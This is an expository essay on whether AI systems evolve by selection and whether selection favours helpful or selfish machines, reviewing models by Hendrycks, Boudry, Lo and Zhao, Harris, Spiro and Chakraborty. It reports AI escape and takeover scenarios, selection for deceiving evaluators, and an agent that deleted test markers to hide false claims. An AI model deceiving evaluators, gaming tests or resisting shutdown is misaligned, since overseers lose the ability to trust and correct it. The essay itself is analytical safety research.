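The average falls by 3, to 33, even though customers favoured the models that ask least. If the company had left the models alone, the average would have risen to 44, and to about 51 a year later at the same rates. Developers who want to hold a trait steady against selection have to keep redesigning, and they have to make larger changes when the types differ more in how fast they multiply.

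Price's equation is true by arithmetic, so it cannot show who does the selecting. The selection part would be 8 whether customers ordered more copies of C or C made the copies itself. The split between selection and redesign also depends on what we count. If the company tries 50 versions of C's successor and releases one, the change is redesign if we count only released models, but selection if we count every version tried. The argument that "AI is under selection" is therefore incomplete without a defined population and an account of what decides which members multiply.

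### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from competition among developers. He expects companies and armed forces to adopt whichever AI agents perform best, because those that hold back will lose to their competitors. He predicts that people will check the agents' work at first, but after months without an error they will drop the checks to save money, then set vaguer goals, and then give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

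His evidence for this step is the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas the deep learning systems that replaced such programs perform better and are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that they will give up obedience, which most customers count as part of performance.

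Hendrycks next argues that selection will act on the agents and favour selfish traits. By "selfish", he means behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has anything like an intention. In one of his examples, one agent is easy to switch off and another has become part of a business's daily operations. Over the years, people will switch off the first and keep the second. Many offices still use an old payroll program for the same reason, although its designers never meant it to be hard to remove.

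He gives a similar argument about rules. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will do better whenever it can cheat safely. An agent that only seems useful can spread as well as one that is useful. He argues that even if some developers build considerate agents, others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

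Finally, selfish agents that are more intelligent than people could escape control. They could persuade their overseers to remove off-switches, and they could take over the design of their successors, so that each generation drifts further from what people intended. This could happen quickly, because many generations of AI could pass in a few minutes.

The conclusion is conditional at every step, and Hendrycks says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. He does not estimate how strong selection would have to be to overcome the developers' redesign, although in the example above the relative strength of the two determined whether the average rose or fell. The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that warnings about AI in general lack a model of this kind.

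### Breeding instead of blind selection

*The Selfish Machine* disputes the inference that systems subject to selection will become selfish. Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree along several dimensions. The most important one for them runs from blind to guided selection. Boudry argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders wanted friendly dogs and did not breed from those that bit people.

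An animal usually counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI models are thoroughly domesticated, more so than most house cats, which choose their own mates, because people decide which models to develop and release. Developers rush to change a chatbot that encourages suicide, and even hostile governments want weapons that obey them. Boudry adds that competition can make products safer, as it did in aviation, where passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous.

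Heylighen reaches a similar view by considering where values come from. Living things must keep feeding and repairing themselves to survive, and natural selection has given them drives to do so. Language models have no such drives. If the power failed, a model would stop running until the data centre's staff restored the supply. Selection on AI comes from users' demands, so it favours usefulness. Heylighen therefore expects AI systems to be submissive, and sees a danger in their flattery, since chatbots that agree with everything have already deepened some users' paranoia.

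That danger makes the argument less reassuring. Flattery spreads because users reward it, sometimes to their own detriment, which fits Hendrycks's description of a system that appears useful. Breeders get the traits they notice and reward, which may not be the traits they want.

Breeding also serves the breeder's interests, which can conflict with other people's. Passengers, who would die in a crash, can refuse to fly with an unsafe airline, but a worker whose job a company automates is not the software's customer and cannot refuse to buy it. Hendrycks calls such automation selfish and Boudry does not, so their disagreement is partly about the meaning of "selfish". Farm animals are a better comparison here than dogs. Cattle are docile towards farmers, who feed and protect them and clear land for them. Livestock now outweigh wild mammals on land many times over, and they did not need to be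 aggressive because people displaced the wild animals for them. Tame AI could similarly crowd out people who own none of it, if its owners kept giving it resources.

Despite his reassurance, Boudry thinks it could become quite dangerous if superintelligent AI systems ever competed in a truly Darwinian environment, with the most ruthless surviving and reproducing. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things. He finds it strange that people who worry about AI neglect natural selection in favour of the argument that any intelligent system would want to preserve itself.

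### Whether breeders stay in charge

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, writing in PNAS in 2026, describe two possible futures for AI that can evolve: one in which people breed the systems, and another in which people no longer control which systems multiply and the environment does the selecting, as it does in the wild. On this view, Boudry describes the present correctly, but it is unclear how long his description will remain accurate. The relevant evidence would be about who decides whether a new version runs, and on whose computers.

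Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the same journal a year earlier whether people and AI might come to evolve as one unit. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, are a precedent because they descend from free-living bacteria. For selection to act on human–AI combinations, the combinations would have to pass Lewontin's test. Families or firms would need to have different AI systems, hand them down, and multiply at different rates because of them. At present millions of people use the same few models, so the combinations vary little. Merging would not guarantee good treatment either, since mitochondria have lost most of their genes and cannot live outside the cell.

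Jan Kulveit and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that competition can favour organisations that rely less on people. Suppose two firms start with equal revenue. One spends 60 per cent of its revenue on wages and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other uses AI for most of its work, spends 20 per cent on wages and grows by 15 per cent a year. After ten years, wages have fallen from 40 to 31 per cent of their combined revenue, although neither firm has changed the share it spends on wages. The first firm might also copy the second, which would be redesign in Price's terms and would make the combined share fall faster.

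This argument is compatible with everything Boudry says about tame machines, because it holds even if AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. But total wages in the example more than double, so, as with a shrinking share of wealth, workers lose only if something they need becomes too expensive or firms stop hiring altogether.

### When variation is designed

Biological mutations are random, whereas developers change models on purpose, increasingly with help from AI systems. In a 1991 essay that Lo and Zhao summarise, Farmer and Belin anticipated that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. They expected evolution to then run far faster than in biology, because organisms would pass on acquired traits directly and improve by design.

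Lo and Zhao quantify the difference in speed. In their model, each member of a large population takes one of two actions, and a shared condition, such as whether the year is wet or dry, determines which action succeeds. Only members that chose the successful action leave offspring. If all members of a lineage take the action more likely to succeed, the lineage dies out the first time that action fails. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of its members taking each action equals the probability that the action succeeds.

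Conditions then change, raising an action's success rate from 40 to 60 per cent. At the start, one member in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population recovers 99 per cent of the growth it is losing through outdated behaviour.

- Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the better-adapted lineage has to replace the other. This takes about 145 generations.
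- Under Lamarckian evolution, named after the French naturalist who thought that animals inherit what their parents acquire, the outdated lineage also learns. It closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passes the improvement on, which takes about 22 generations.
- Under agent-directed evolution, members also produce new variants of themselves and keep the best before learning. With one variant per generation this takes about 6 generations, and with ten variants about 4.

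Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better type starts out rare. Under the paper's formula, each tenfold cut in its starting share adds about 28 generations. The other two types of evolution can start with no well-adapted members, but their speed depends on the generous assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always picks the best. Lamarckian evolution would also have a lower long-run rate than Darwinian evolution if learning closed less than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation.

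Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluator aims at the wrong target, agents settle on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by deleting the markers that testers used to detect when it had falsely claimed to use a tool. Selection still rewards what really succeeds, so in Lo and Zhao's model the correct lineage eventually takes over. Smaller errors in the target take longer to correct. If the right figure is 60 per cent and the evaluator aims for 50, the remaining loss halves about every 17 generations. If it aims for 55, the loss halves about every 68.

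Selection looks beneficial in this model because Lo and Zhao define success as leaving offspring. We can also treat the evaluator's target as what people want and the environment as what the market rewards. Under this reading, the lineage that people train reaches their target, then slowly loses ground to a lineage that does what the market rewards. This is a mathematical version of Hendrycks's fear, and it requires at least one lineage outside the evaluators' control, since selection cannot spread a type that doesn't exist. The loss is slower when what people want is closer to what the market rewards.

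Harris asks instead whether designed evolution improves anything. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that selection without mutation can only raise the average rate at which a population multiplies. In the example with three models, W would rise from 2 to 2.6 in a year if nobody redesigned them. Harris shows that the average need not rise when programs design their own successors. His model is a branching tree in which a successor can be quite unlike its parent and no branch returns to an earlier program. People decide how much computing each program's successors receive, but they do not control what the program designs. A line of programs could design worse and worse successors until it died out.

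In this model, the program whose descendants multiply fastest on average over many generations wins in the long run, even if another performs better today. A mediocre program that designs good successors can therefore beat a better-performing one that doesn't. Harris finds that the population must improve if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only reproduces itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population ends up close to the highest level it can reach, because locked copies preserve good designs even when other successors turn out badly.

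Harris then lets a program's share of computing depend on its real usefulness plus its success at deceiving the people who judge it. Under the same conditions, both usefulness and deception rise to their maximum. People in this model control reproduction completely, as breeders do, but still select for deception, which is a problem for the claim that guided selection is safe.

The result depends on deception always increasing fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing resources, deception would lower fitness and selection would remove it. Harris also assumes that usefulness and deceptiveness are independent, and leaves out communication between programs and the merging of their code. He suggests judging programs by objective tests instead of human opinion, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. Programs could still cheat on the tests,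 as the agent that deleted the markers did.

### Comparing AI architectures with genomes

Some claims about whether automated systems evolve by natural selection can be checked against data. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, compared changes to AI designs with mutations in living things. He collected 935 experiments from 161 publications. In each experiment, researchers removed or altered one component of a system and measured the effect on its performance. Biologists do something similar when they disable a gene.

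Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68 per cent made the system worse, 19 per cent made little difference and 13 per cent improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, between 1 and 6 per cent of mutations are beneficial. The shape of the distribution of effects was closest to that of fruit flies and yeast, while the proportions were closer to those of viruses. Spiro concludes that the pattern comes from the structure of the possible designs rather than the method of searching them. He attributes the larger beneficial share to engineers trying changes they expect to help.

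The match is weaker than it appears from these numbers. For most of the organisms, Spiro had no data beyond published summaries, so he generated artificial samples from them. The beneficial share also depends on how he gathered the experiments. None of the 140 he selected by hand improved performance, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. He explains that the first set contained only removals, while the second also included substitutions. He concedes that any machine with many specialised parts might show the same shape, since removing a random part from an aeroplane usually makes it fly worse.

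His other evidence is about how designs spread. He counted 125 named architectures between 2012 and 2024, and their cumulative number follows a curve that levels off at about 142, as the number of species sometimes does in a new habitat. He also found 14 features that different groups invented three or more times, much as eyes evolved repeatedly in animals. Even if these patterns hold up, engineers who read the same papers and face the same problems might produce them without the kind of selection Hendrycks describes.

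Even a perfect match would not settle the argument about people and machines. Spiro measures performance on a task, whereas fitness in Lewontin's test is how fast a type multiplies, and a model can perform well but sell badly. We also can't tell from the distribution of good and bad changes who chooses among them, since wolves and dogs have similar mutations even though people bred only dogs.

### A verdict for each level

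The running copies of an AI model do not evolve, because new copies inherit almost nothing from earlier ones' experience. This would change if agents routinely passed edited code or notes to new copies, and natural selection in the strict sense would begin if they did so on computers that nobody controlled. AI agents have copied themselves to other computers in controlled tests, but this is far from a population that pays for its own hardware and multiplies without people.

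Model lineages evolve, and at present the selection is artificial. It favours whatever buyers and testers reward, usually usefulness to the buyer. It can also favour flattery, skill at passing tests and being hard to replace, even while people remain in control. The selection would become natural to the extent that AI systems, or nobody in particular, decided which successors run.

Companies pass Lewontin's test only weakly, since they seldom reproduce and can change their habits at will. Selection among them still matters, because no one chooses the overall result as a breeder would. Customers choose products and investors choose returns, and companies can come to need fewer people without anyone having wanted that. Hendrycks's concern about competition is more convincing for companies than for the models, although imitation between companies probably has more effect than selection.

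States form and disappear too rarely for natural selection to explain much about them. A government that neglected its people to spend more on machines would be making a choice, partly in response to what it expected other governments to do.

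## Predicting whether selection favours systems that help people

People do most of the selecting among AI models today, so we might expect them to keep choosing helpful ones. Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks had neglected this possibility. In his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he objected that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments, although biology and economics have many models he could have used.

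Cowen wanted any such model to include two ideas. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant any more than a ruthless employee. The second idea is that people can offer AI systems contracts that pay for results. A system that does not mind risk could bear the whole gain or loss from its work, which would give it a full incentive to work well. A system that avoids risk would do less than its owner wants. If it did nothing, people would stop investing in it and it would stop multiplying.

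Cowen expected both ideas to hold "at least" in the early days of AI. A model also has to cover the later period, when machines may need less from people. Lo and Zhao built such a model in their November 2026 paper on coexistence, which is separate from their comparison of Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution.

### Helping as insurance

Each copy in the model either spends everything it earns on running more copies or spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public-health work. A lineage passes on f, the share of its copies that provide such a service. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

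Selection favours helping people only if the lineages that help get something that the others don't. Helping seems to put a lineage at a disadvantage because it leaves less to reinvest, and people's gratitude towards machines in general doesn't remove that disadvantage. If helpful machines make people richer, and people then give more support to all machines, the lineages that contributed nothing gain as much as those that helped.

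Lo and Zhao find that helping people can give a lineage an advantage when its copies fail. The copies share weights, chips and power supplies, so a faulty update, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop all of them at once. Many then run again only if somebody repairs them. If people mostly repair the copies that helped them, a lineage that helps people gives up some resources in normal times but is more likely to recover after a failure.

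Suppose a share f of a lineage's copies help people in every generation, and helping takes 10 per cent of a copy's earnings. The lineage cannot repair itself, and people repair every helpful copy and no others. One failure occurs in 50 generations, and only the share f survives it. In each of the other 49 generations, the lineage's growth factor is 1 − 0.1f times that of a lineage without helpers. Its final size is therefore proportional to f(1 − 0.1f)^49.

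| Share of copies that help | Final size compared with the best lineage |
|---|---|
| 0 | Extinct |
| 0.05 | 53 per cent |
| 0.20 | 100 per cent |
| 0.50 | 54 per cent |
| 1 | 8 per cent |

The lineage in which one copy in five helps ends up largest. It grows slightly more slowly in each ordinary generation, but enough of its copies survive the failure for it to recover quickly.

The same calculation works for any number of generations. A lineage's final size is a product of growth factors, and logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the type with the highest average log growth ends up largest in the long run. If a failure happens with probability p in each generation, the part of that average that depends on f is

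p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest where p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. Here f is the share of helpers in the lineage, p is the probability of failure and c is the cost of helpers. With a failure probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, selection favours a share of 0.20. Comparing lineages by average offspring would give the wrong answer, because a lineage without helpers has the most offspring in nearly every generation but loses all of them when a failure occurs.

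The argument depends on failures being shared across copies. If failures struck copies independently, a large lineage would lose a steady 2 per cent of its copies, and average offspring would be the right measure. With the same numbers, selection would then favour giving no help, unless repairing a copy gave it about five times as many successors as an ordinary generation does.

### Leakage and self-repair

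People make mistakes about which copies helped them, and machines may learn to repair themselves. Let q be the share of repair decisions that people get right, so that they repair a helpful copy with probability q and any other copy with probability 1 − q. Let x be the lineage's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to repair it. The selected share is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2q − 1) − (1 − p)x/(2q − 1)

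or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the insurance value of helping. The second is leakage, the repairs that reach copies that did nothing to earn them. The third is self-repair, which protects a lineage without any need to please people. Lo and Zhao call these terms hedge, leakage and substitution.

If people get 95 per cent of decisions right, leakage is 0.98 × 0.05/0.90 ≈ 0.05 and the selected share falls from 0.20 to about 0.15. The table gives the selected share for other values, with the same failure probability of 0.02 and cost of 0.10.

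| Repair decisions that are right | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5 per cent of human capacity | At 10 per cent | At 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 95 per cent | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 90 per cent | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with perfect aim, machines stop helping once their capacity for self-repair reaches about a fifth of human capacity. They could therefore stop helping long before they could do without people. Aim matters just as much, since when it is below about 85.5 per cent, selection does not favour helping, even for machines that cannot repair themselves.

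People probably could not aim this well, because their interests differ. A company restores the copies that earn it money, whether or not they help anyone else. If owners repaired helpful and unhelpful copies equally, q would be one half, and Lo and Zhao show that the selected share would be zero.

The calculation also assumes that copies of a lineage act independently, some helping and others not, but copies of one model often behave alike. If they all did the same thing in each generation, a lineage could no longer mix the two actions, and selection would favour either full help or none. With the same 0.02 and 0.10, Lo and Zhao's formula for this case gives a stricter condition: selection would favour helping only if people got more than 99.4 per cent of their repair decisions right, and self-repair at 0.6 per cent of human capacity would be enough to end all helping.

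Selection favours more helping if people also reward helpful copies in ordinary generations, for instance with extra chips or money. This is close to Cowen's first idea. If people reward every helpful copy and no others, a reward worth 5 per cent of a copy's earnings halves the net loss from helping and doubles the share of helpful copies that selection favours, to 0.40. Once the rewards make up for the whole loss, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. If people tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones with 95 per cent accuracy, this takes a reward of about 11 per cent of earnings (0.10/0.90), however well the machines can repair themselves.

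Most of the pessimistic results in Lo and Zhao's paper assume that people offer no such rewards. Machines that depend on payments from satisfied customers would do better than the formula above implies, as long as the customers are also the people who need help. But a fixed budget for rewards, like a fixed capacity for repairs, provides less per copy as the number of copies grows.

### How machines come to need people less

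Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which lineages could stop depending on human repair, even if people's repair decisions stay as accurate as they are. The first is to spend earnings on spare chips and backup power instead of on helping people. Suppose people get 95 per cent of repair decisions right and can restore the whole lineage. If a tenth of the copies help people, this takes 1 per cent of the lineage's earnings and saves an extra 9 per cent of its copies in a failure. Selection favours self-repair if spending that 1 per cent on the lineage's own equipment would save more than 9 per cent.

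A lineage does best by putting everything into whichever form of insurance is cheaper, helping people or buying backup equipment. If the price of the equipment falls gradually, the share that selection favours spending on help could therefore stay the same for years and then drop abruptly to zero.

The second way needs no new technology. Suppose people can repair one million copies in total, and a lineage can restore 5 per cent of its own copies. If people aim their repairs perfectly, the selected share is 0.15 when there are one million copies and 0.10 when there are two million. It reaches zero just above four million, because people's repairs are spread too thinly to be worth earning.

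The share stays at zero if machines can keep multiplying without people. In this example, they can if their number grows by more than about 6 per cent in an ordinary generation. If it grows more slowly, failures keep cutting the population back below four million, and helping can return.

### Who pays for the checking

Finding out which copies helped takes time and money. Lo and Zhao add a second kind of person to the model, who repairs copies without checking and so gets half the decisions right. If the people who check get 95 per cent right, and the failure probability and cost are the same as before, more than 79 per cent of people have to check before selection favours any help from machines, even if the machines cannot repair themselves.

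Checking also puts careful people at a disadvantage. If helpful machines benefit everybody equally, careful people do worse than careless ones at every stage, and selection removes them in the model. Checking is then a public good, like street lighting, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for it. If careful people get some benefit that careless people do not, checking can survive, but only if enough people check from the start. If too few do, the machines do not help, so careful people get no extra benefit.

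The model treats carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads through differences in how fast groups of people grow. That is hard to take literally, because people who check their software do not have noticeably fewer children. People change such habits within a few years, by imitation or because a law requires it. But the incentive to free-ride is real, since a firm that pays for thorough audits while its rivals benefit without paying will be tempted to stop. Governments usually deal with such problems by funding the good from taxes or making everybody pay.

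### Enough help to survive

A lineage that helps a little may still do people more harm than good. Lo and Zhao assume that human population growth in each generation is

growth without machines + exposure × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm)

Exposure is the influence of machines on human population growth, and it rises with the number of machines per person. Suppose the logarithm of the human population grows by 0.20 per generation without machines. Suppose also that each unit of exposure would add 0.20 to this growth if every machine helped people and subtract 0.10 if none did. If one machine in five helps, each unit changes growth by 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.04, so the population shrinks once exposure passes 5.

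If exposure can rise without limit, the human population grows only when the helpful share is above 0.10/(0.20 + 0.10), or a third. If exposure can never exceed 4, the threshold falls to a sixth, so a lineage with a share of 0.20 leaves the human population growing. But at a failure probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, the share reaches a sixth only if people get about 97 per cent of repair decisions right, even if machines have no self-repair. Some helping survives at any accuracy above 85.5 per cent, so between these two accuracies machines help people but the human population still declines.

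Machines that cannot repair themselves are less dangerous. As the human population declines, people can repair fewer machines, each failure destroys more of the machine population, and the machines do less harm to people. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case, if exposure has an upper limit, human numbers cannot fall to zero. Butler's guess that dependence would protect people is partly right here, though for a different reason than he gave. The result does not require machines that benefit people, and the human population may go through long declines before it recovers.

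When machines can repair themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a human population whose capacity for repair grows with its size. The share of machines that help people starts below the 0.32 that people need. Because there are few machines at first, the human population grows, its repair capacity rises and helping becomes more worthwhile. Meanwhile, the machines multiply and gain influence. With the simulation's values, the share passes 0.32 once human repair capacity is about six times the machines' own.

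In one run, five failures in the first human generation held the machines back, and the helpful share passed 0.32 after four human generations. In another run with the same starting point, only one failure occurred, the machines grew faster, and the human population fell towards zero. People won the race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures happened.

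That figure comes from one set of invented values. To see how much the values matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets at random, with failure probabilities between 0.1 and 5 per cent, costs between 2 and 50 per cent, and no self-repair. The selected share exceeded the share people need in only 2.4 per cent of the draws, and exceeded zero in 7.9 per cent. Narrowing or shifting any one of four ranges in people's favour raised the 2.4 per cent to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent, and changing all four raised it to 99.7 per cent. Adding rewards in ordinary generations, worth 20 per cent of earnings, raised the 2.4 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

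Lo and Zhao warn that these fractions are not probabilities and that the thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has a record of how often failures of the required kind occur, so the range for p is a guess. People do not necessarily die out in the other 97.6 per cent of draws. Lo and Zhao's theorem about when insufficient help eliminates people applies only if machines can outgrow people without human repairs, and machines with no self-repair cannot.

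### Penalties and the speed of change

People can also punish unhelpful systems by restricting their deployment, which is more direct than withholding repairs. Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties leave selfishness profitable and that moderate ones can favour real help. If checks are imperfect, very heavy penalties can favour systems that only look helpful or that run where people cannot reach them. To impose penalties, people must also be able to manage without the systems they are punishing. If AI failures are rare, maintaining that ability may seem wasteful, and people may lose the power to impose penalties without deciding to give it up.

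When the penalties end, behaviour may take a long time to change. In three simulated cases, Lo and Zhao removed the controls and followed the machines for one human generation, or 50 machine generations. The average helpful share was still at least 0.87 by then, although it was heading for values between 0.20 and 0.48. The median time to get close to those values was between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. People who saw machines still being helpful decades after the controls ended could therefore badly misjudge how helpful they would eventually be.

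These slow adjustments make the simulation of the race less reliable. The simulation assumes that machines adopt the helpful share that maximizes their own growth as soon as conditions change, yet the race is often over within ten human generations. Selection alone might be too slow to raise or lower the helpful share in time. Lineages that learn would usually adjust faster, according to Lo and Zhao's comparison of the types of evolution, and so would lineages that developers redesign. But what machines learn depends on what their training rewards.

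### Learning to keep a rule

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent whose copies each choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. The environment rewards finishing the task in some generations and following the rule in others, and the rewarded choice is the same for every copy in a generation. As in Lo and Zhao's comparison of the types of evolution, the fastest-growing lineage divides its copies between the two choices in proportion to how often each is rewarded. If people never reward breaking a particular rule, the fastest-growing lineage has no copies that break it.

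A developer rarely knows these proportions in advance. The developer could reward only the task. Lineages that always finish the task grow fastest in a test environment where an automated scorer checks nothing else, but they die out the first time people reward conduct instead. The developer could also give the task and the rule fixed weights. An agent built this way will almost certainly share a confidential document if the request is urgent enough, because a large enough reward for the task outweighs any fixed weight on the rule.

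The third option is an agent that counts what people have rewarded in each situation and acts in proportion to those counts. It learns both strict rules and compromises without being told which is which. Brennan and colleagues call this socialization and ask how much of it lasts if developers later train the agent in an environment that rewards only task performance.

Suppose the agent has met a situation 1,000 times and people rewarded it for following the rule every time. Half of its copies will break the rule after 1,000 exposures to task-only training, but some will break it much sooner. An evaluator who checks one copy at each exposure will more likely than not have seen a violation after 37 exposures, or after about 4 if they check 100 copies each time. The earlier training protects the rule much less in agents that forget. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new experience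 breaks the rule at least half the time after 7 exposures, however long people spent teaching it.

An absolute ban built into the agent would not wear off, but experience could not correct it if it were wrong. Brennan and colleagues prefer a ban when a single violation could end the deployment and people are confident about the rule. They tested their theory on small neural networks, which showed similar effects of training targets and memory, but they do not claim the same holds for commercial language models.

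Their result supports Cowen but also limits what he can conclude. People who reward good conduct can get it, even from copies that have no wish to behave well. But in this model the agent learns whatever its environment rewards, which can include flattery or harming people outside the transaction. Some rewards in AI training come from automated scorers, and these match what the developer wants only to the extent that the developer thought of everything worth scoring.

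The model also depends on all copies facing the same verdict. If each customer judged their own copy separately, the lineage would do best if every copy always took the action customers reward more often. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if people reward the task 80 per cent of the time and all copies face the same verdict in only half of the generations, the best share of copies on the task is 88 per cent. Separate judgments can therefore make an agent less careful about a rule that only a minority of customers care about.

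### Mutual benefit under governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also expects mutual benefit only under certain conditions, but gives governance the main role. People supply machines with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and machines supply people with memory, prediction and physical work. In the formal model, every person and AI system has levels of physical security, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a level of freedom to develop. The model does not include lineages or selection.

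Chakraborty proves that the system settles into a single stable state if the forces that restrain it, including governance, are strong enough compared with the benefits that people and machines give each other. More governance makes this condition easier to meet. Restraint matters because mutual benefit is a form of feedback, and if each side's growth boosts the other's without limit, a small advantage for one side can become domination.

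Chakraborty's proof that society reaches a high point on a coexistence score assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. The score adds up safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and room for development, and subtracts conflict. The proof assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises this score fastest, but real companies and governments follow their own goals, and nothing makes them raise a score for coexistence.

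Chakraborty's simulations use a simpler set of equations, which track only the condition of people, the development of AI, governance and conflict. Of the starting points on a grid, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state with few benefits in which the system got stuck. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. The proof allows only one final state, so its condition cannot hold in the version that Chakraborty simulated.

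In Chakraborty's simulations, an index of coexistence fell from 0.99 in the baseline case to 0.32 without governance and 0.35 with too much of it. Excessive governance prevented domination, but it also suppressed AI development and its benefits. Chakraborty describes the simulations as illustrations, not measurements of any society.

The similarity between Chakraborty's 52.5 per cent and Lo and Zhao's 52 per cent is a coincidence. Chakraborty counted starting points in a model without chance, whereas Lo and Zhao counted random sequences of failures from a single starting point. Neither number estimates how likely people are to do well.

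The two models imply different priorities for developers and governments. In Chakraborty's model, the priority is to establish governance before AI becomes too advanced. In Lo and Zhao's, governance helps only if people keep directing resources to helpful systems after the restrictions end. Lo and Zhao's condition is more useful in practice because it depends on things researchers could try to measure: how accurately people reward help, how much a system gives up by helping, and how much machines can do for themselves.

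### What the growth formula leaves out

The weakest part of Lo and Zhao's model is the formula for human growth, which doesn't include electricity, land, chips or prices. They assume the size of the benefit and the harm instead of working them out from what machines use, and they acknowledge that the formula is not derived from a model of production or resource allocation. Their conclusion that machines may help people but not enough for them to survive therefore follows mathematically from their assumptions, but how much help would be enough is unknown.

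Including resource competition makes the requirement harder to meet. The formula omits the power that helpful copies use, which is as much as selfish copies use and leaves less for people. If every copy, helpful or selfish, lowers human growth by 0.05 per unit of exposure through the resources it takes, the benefit in the earlier example falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and the harm rises from 0.10 to 0.15. People would then need half of all copies to help, instead of a third.

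Limits on resources could also work in people's favour. The formula sets no limit on either population, so exposure can keep rising until even a modest net harm is fatal. On a finite planet, machines eventually run short of power or minerals. If these shortages keep exposure below 4 in the same example, before the correction for resource use, a lineage with one helper in five does not make the human population shrink. Human survival therefore depends partly on the carrying capacity for machines, which the model omits.

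The formula also assumes that the human population would grow steadily without machines, which is no longer true of most rich countries. As with the Lotka–Volterra equations, a falling population in those countries would not show that machines were helping too little.

A resource-based model could replace the assumed benefit and harm with quantities that engineers already measure. If each copy uses one unit of electricity and one copy in five helps, each helper has to produce or save five units to leave people with as much electricity as before. A helper that designs a better solar panel might do that many times over, while one that answers questions about public health would save lives without adding any electricity.

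## Using evolutionary games to model conflict over resources

In the models so far, each machine has a fixed effect on people, either helpful or harmful. In a conflict, however, the value of a behaviour depends on how others respond to it. Threatening a rival is beneficial if the rival gives way but can be ruinous if the rival fights back. Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread under these conditions. Its players inherit or copy their behaviour, and behaviours with higher payoffs become more common. The players need no foresight, unlike the utility and the data-centre company in the earlier game over a power line.

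### Hawks and doves in one population

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the best-known evolutionary game about conflict over resources in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In their Hawk–Dove game, two animals want the same resource. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove threatens but retreats if the other animal attacks.

Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury costs 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or getting hurt, so its average payoff is (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two doves share the resource. The table gives the payoff to the animal in the left-hand column.

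| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

The replicator equation describes how the mix changes. If x is the share of a population that uses some strategy, then

dx/dt = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff)

A strategy therefore spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If 20 per cent of the animals are hawks, a hawk expects 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.6, and a dove expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The average is 1.8, so the hawks' share grows at a rate of 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8. If 60 per cent are hawks, a hawk expects −0.2 and a dove 0.8, so the hawks' share shrinks. The two payoffs are equal when the hawks' share is the prize divided by the cost of injury, here 40 per cent. The population settles there from any mixed starting point.

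At that mix, each animal's expected payoff is 1.2, although each would earn 2 in a population of only doves. Fisher's result that selection can only raise average fitness does not apply here, because each type's payoff depends on how common the other types are.

The 40 per cent can mean that two animals in five always fight, or that every animal fights two times in five. In the second case the strategy is evolutionarily stable, which means a small minority using any other strategy dies out. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives two conditions for this. No invader may do better against the residents than the residents do against each other. If an invader does equally well, the residents must do better against invaders than invaders do against each other.

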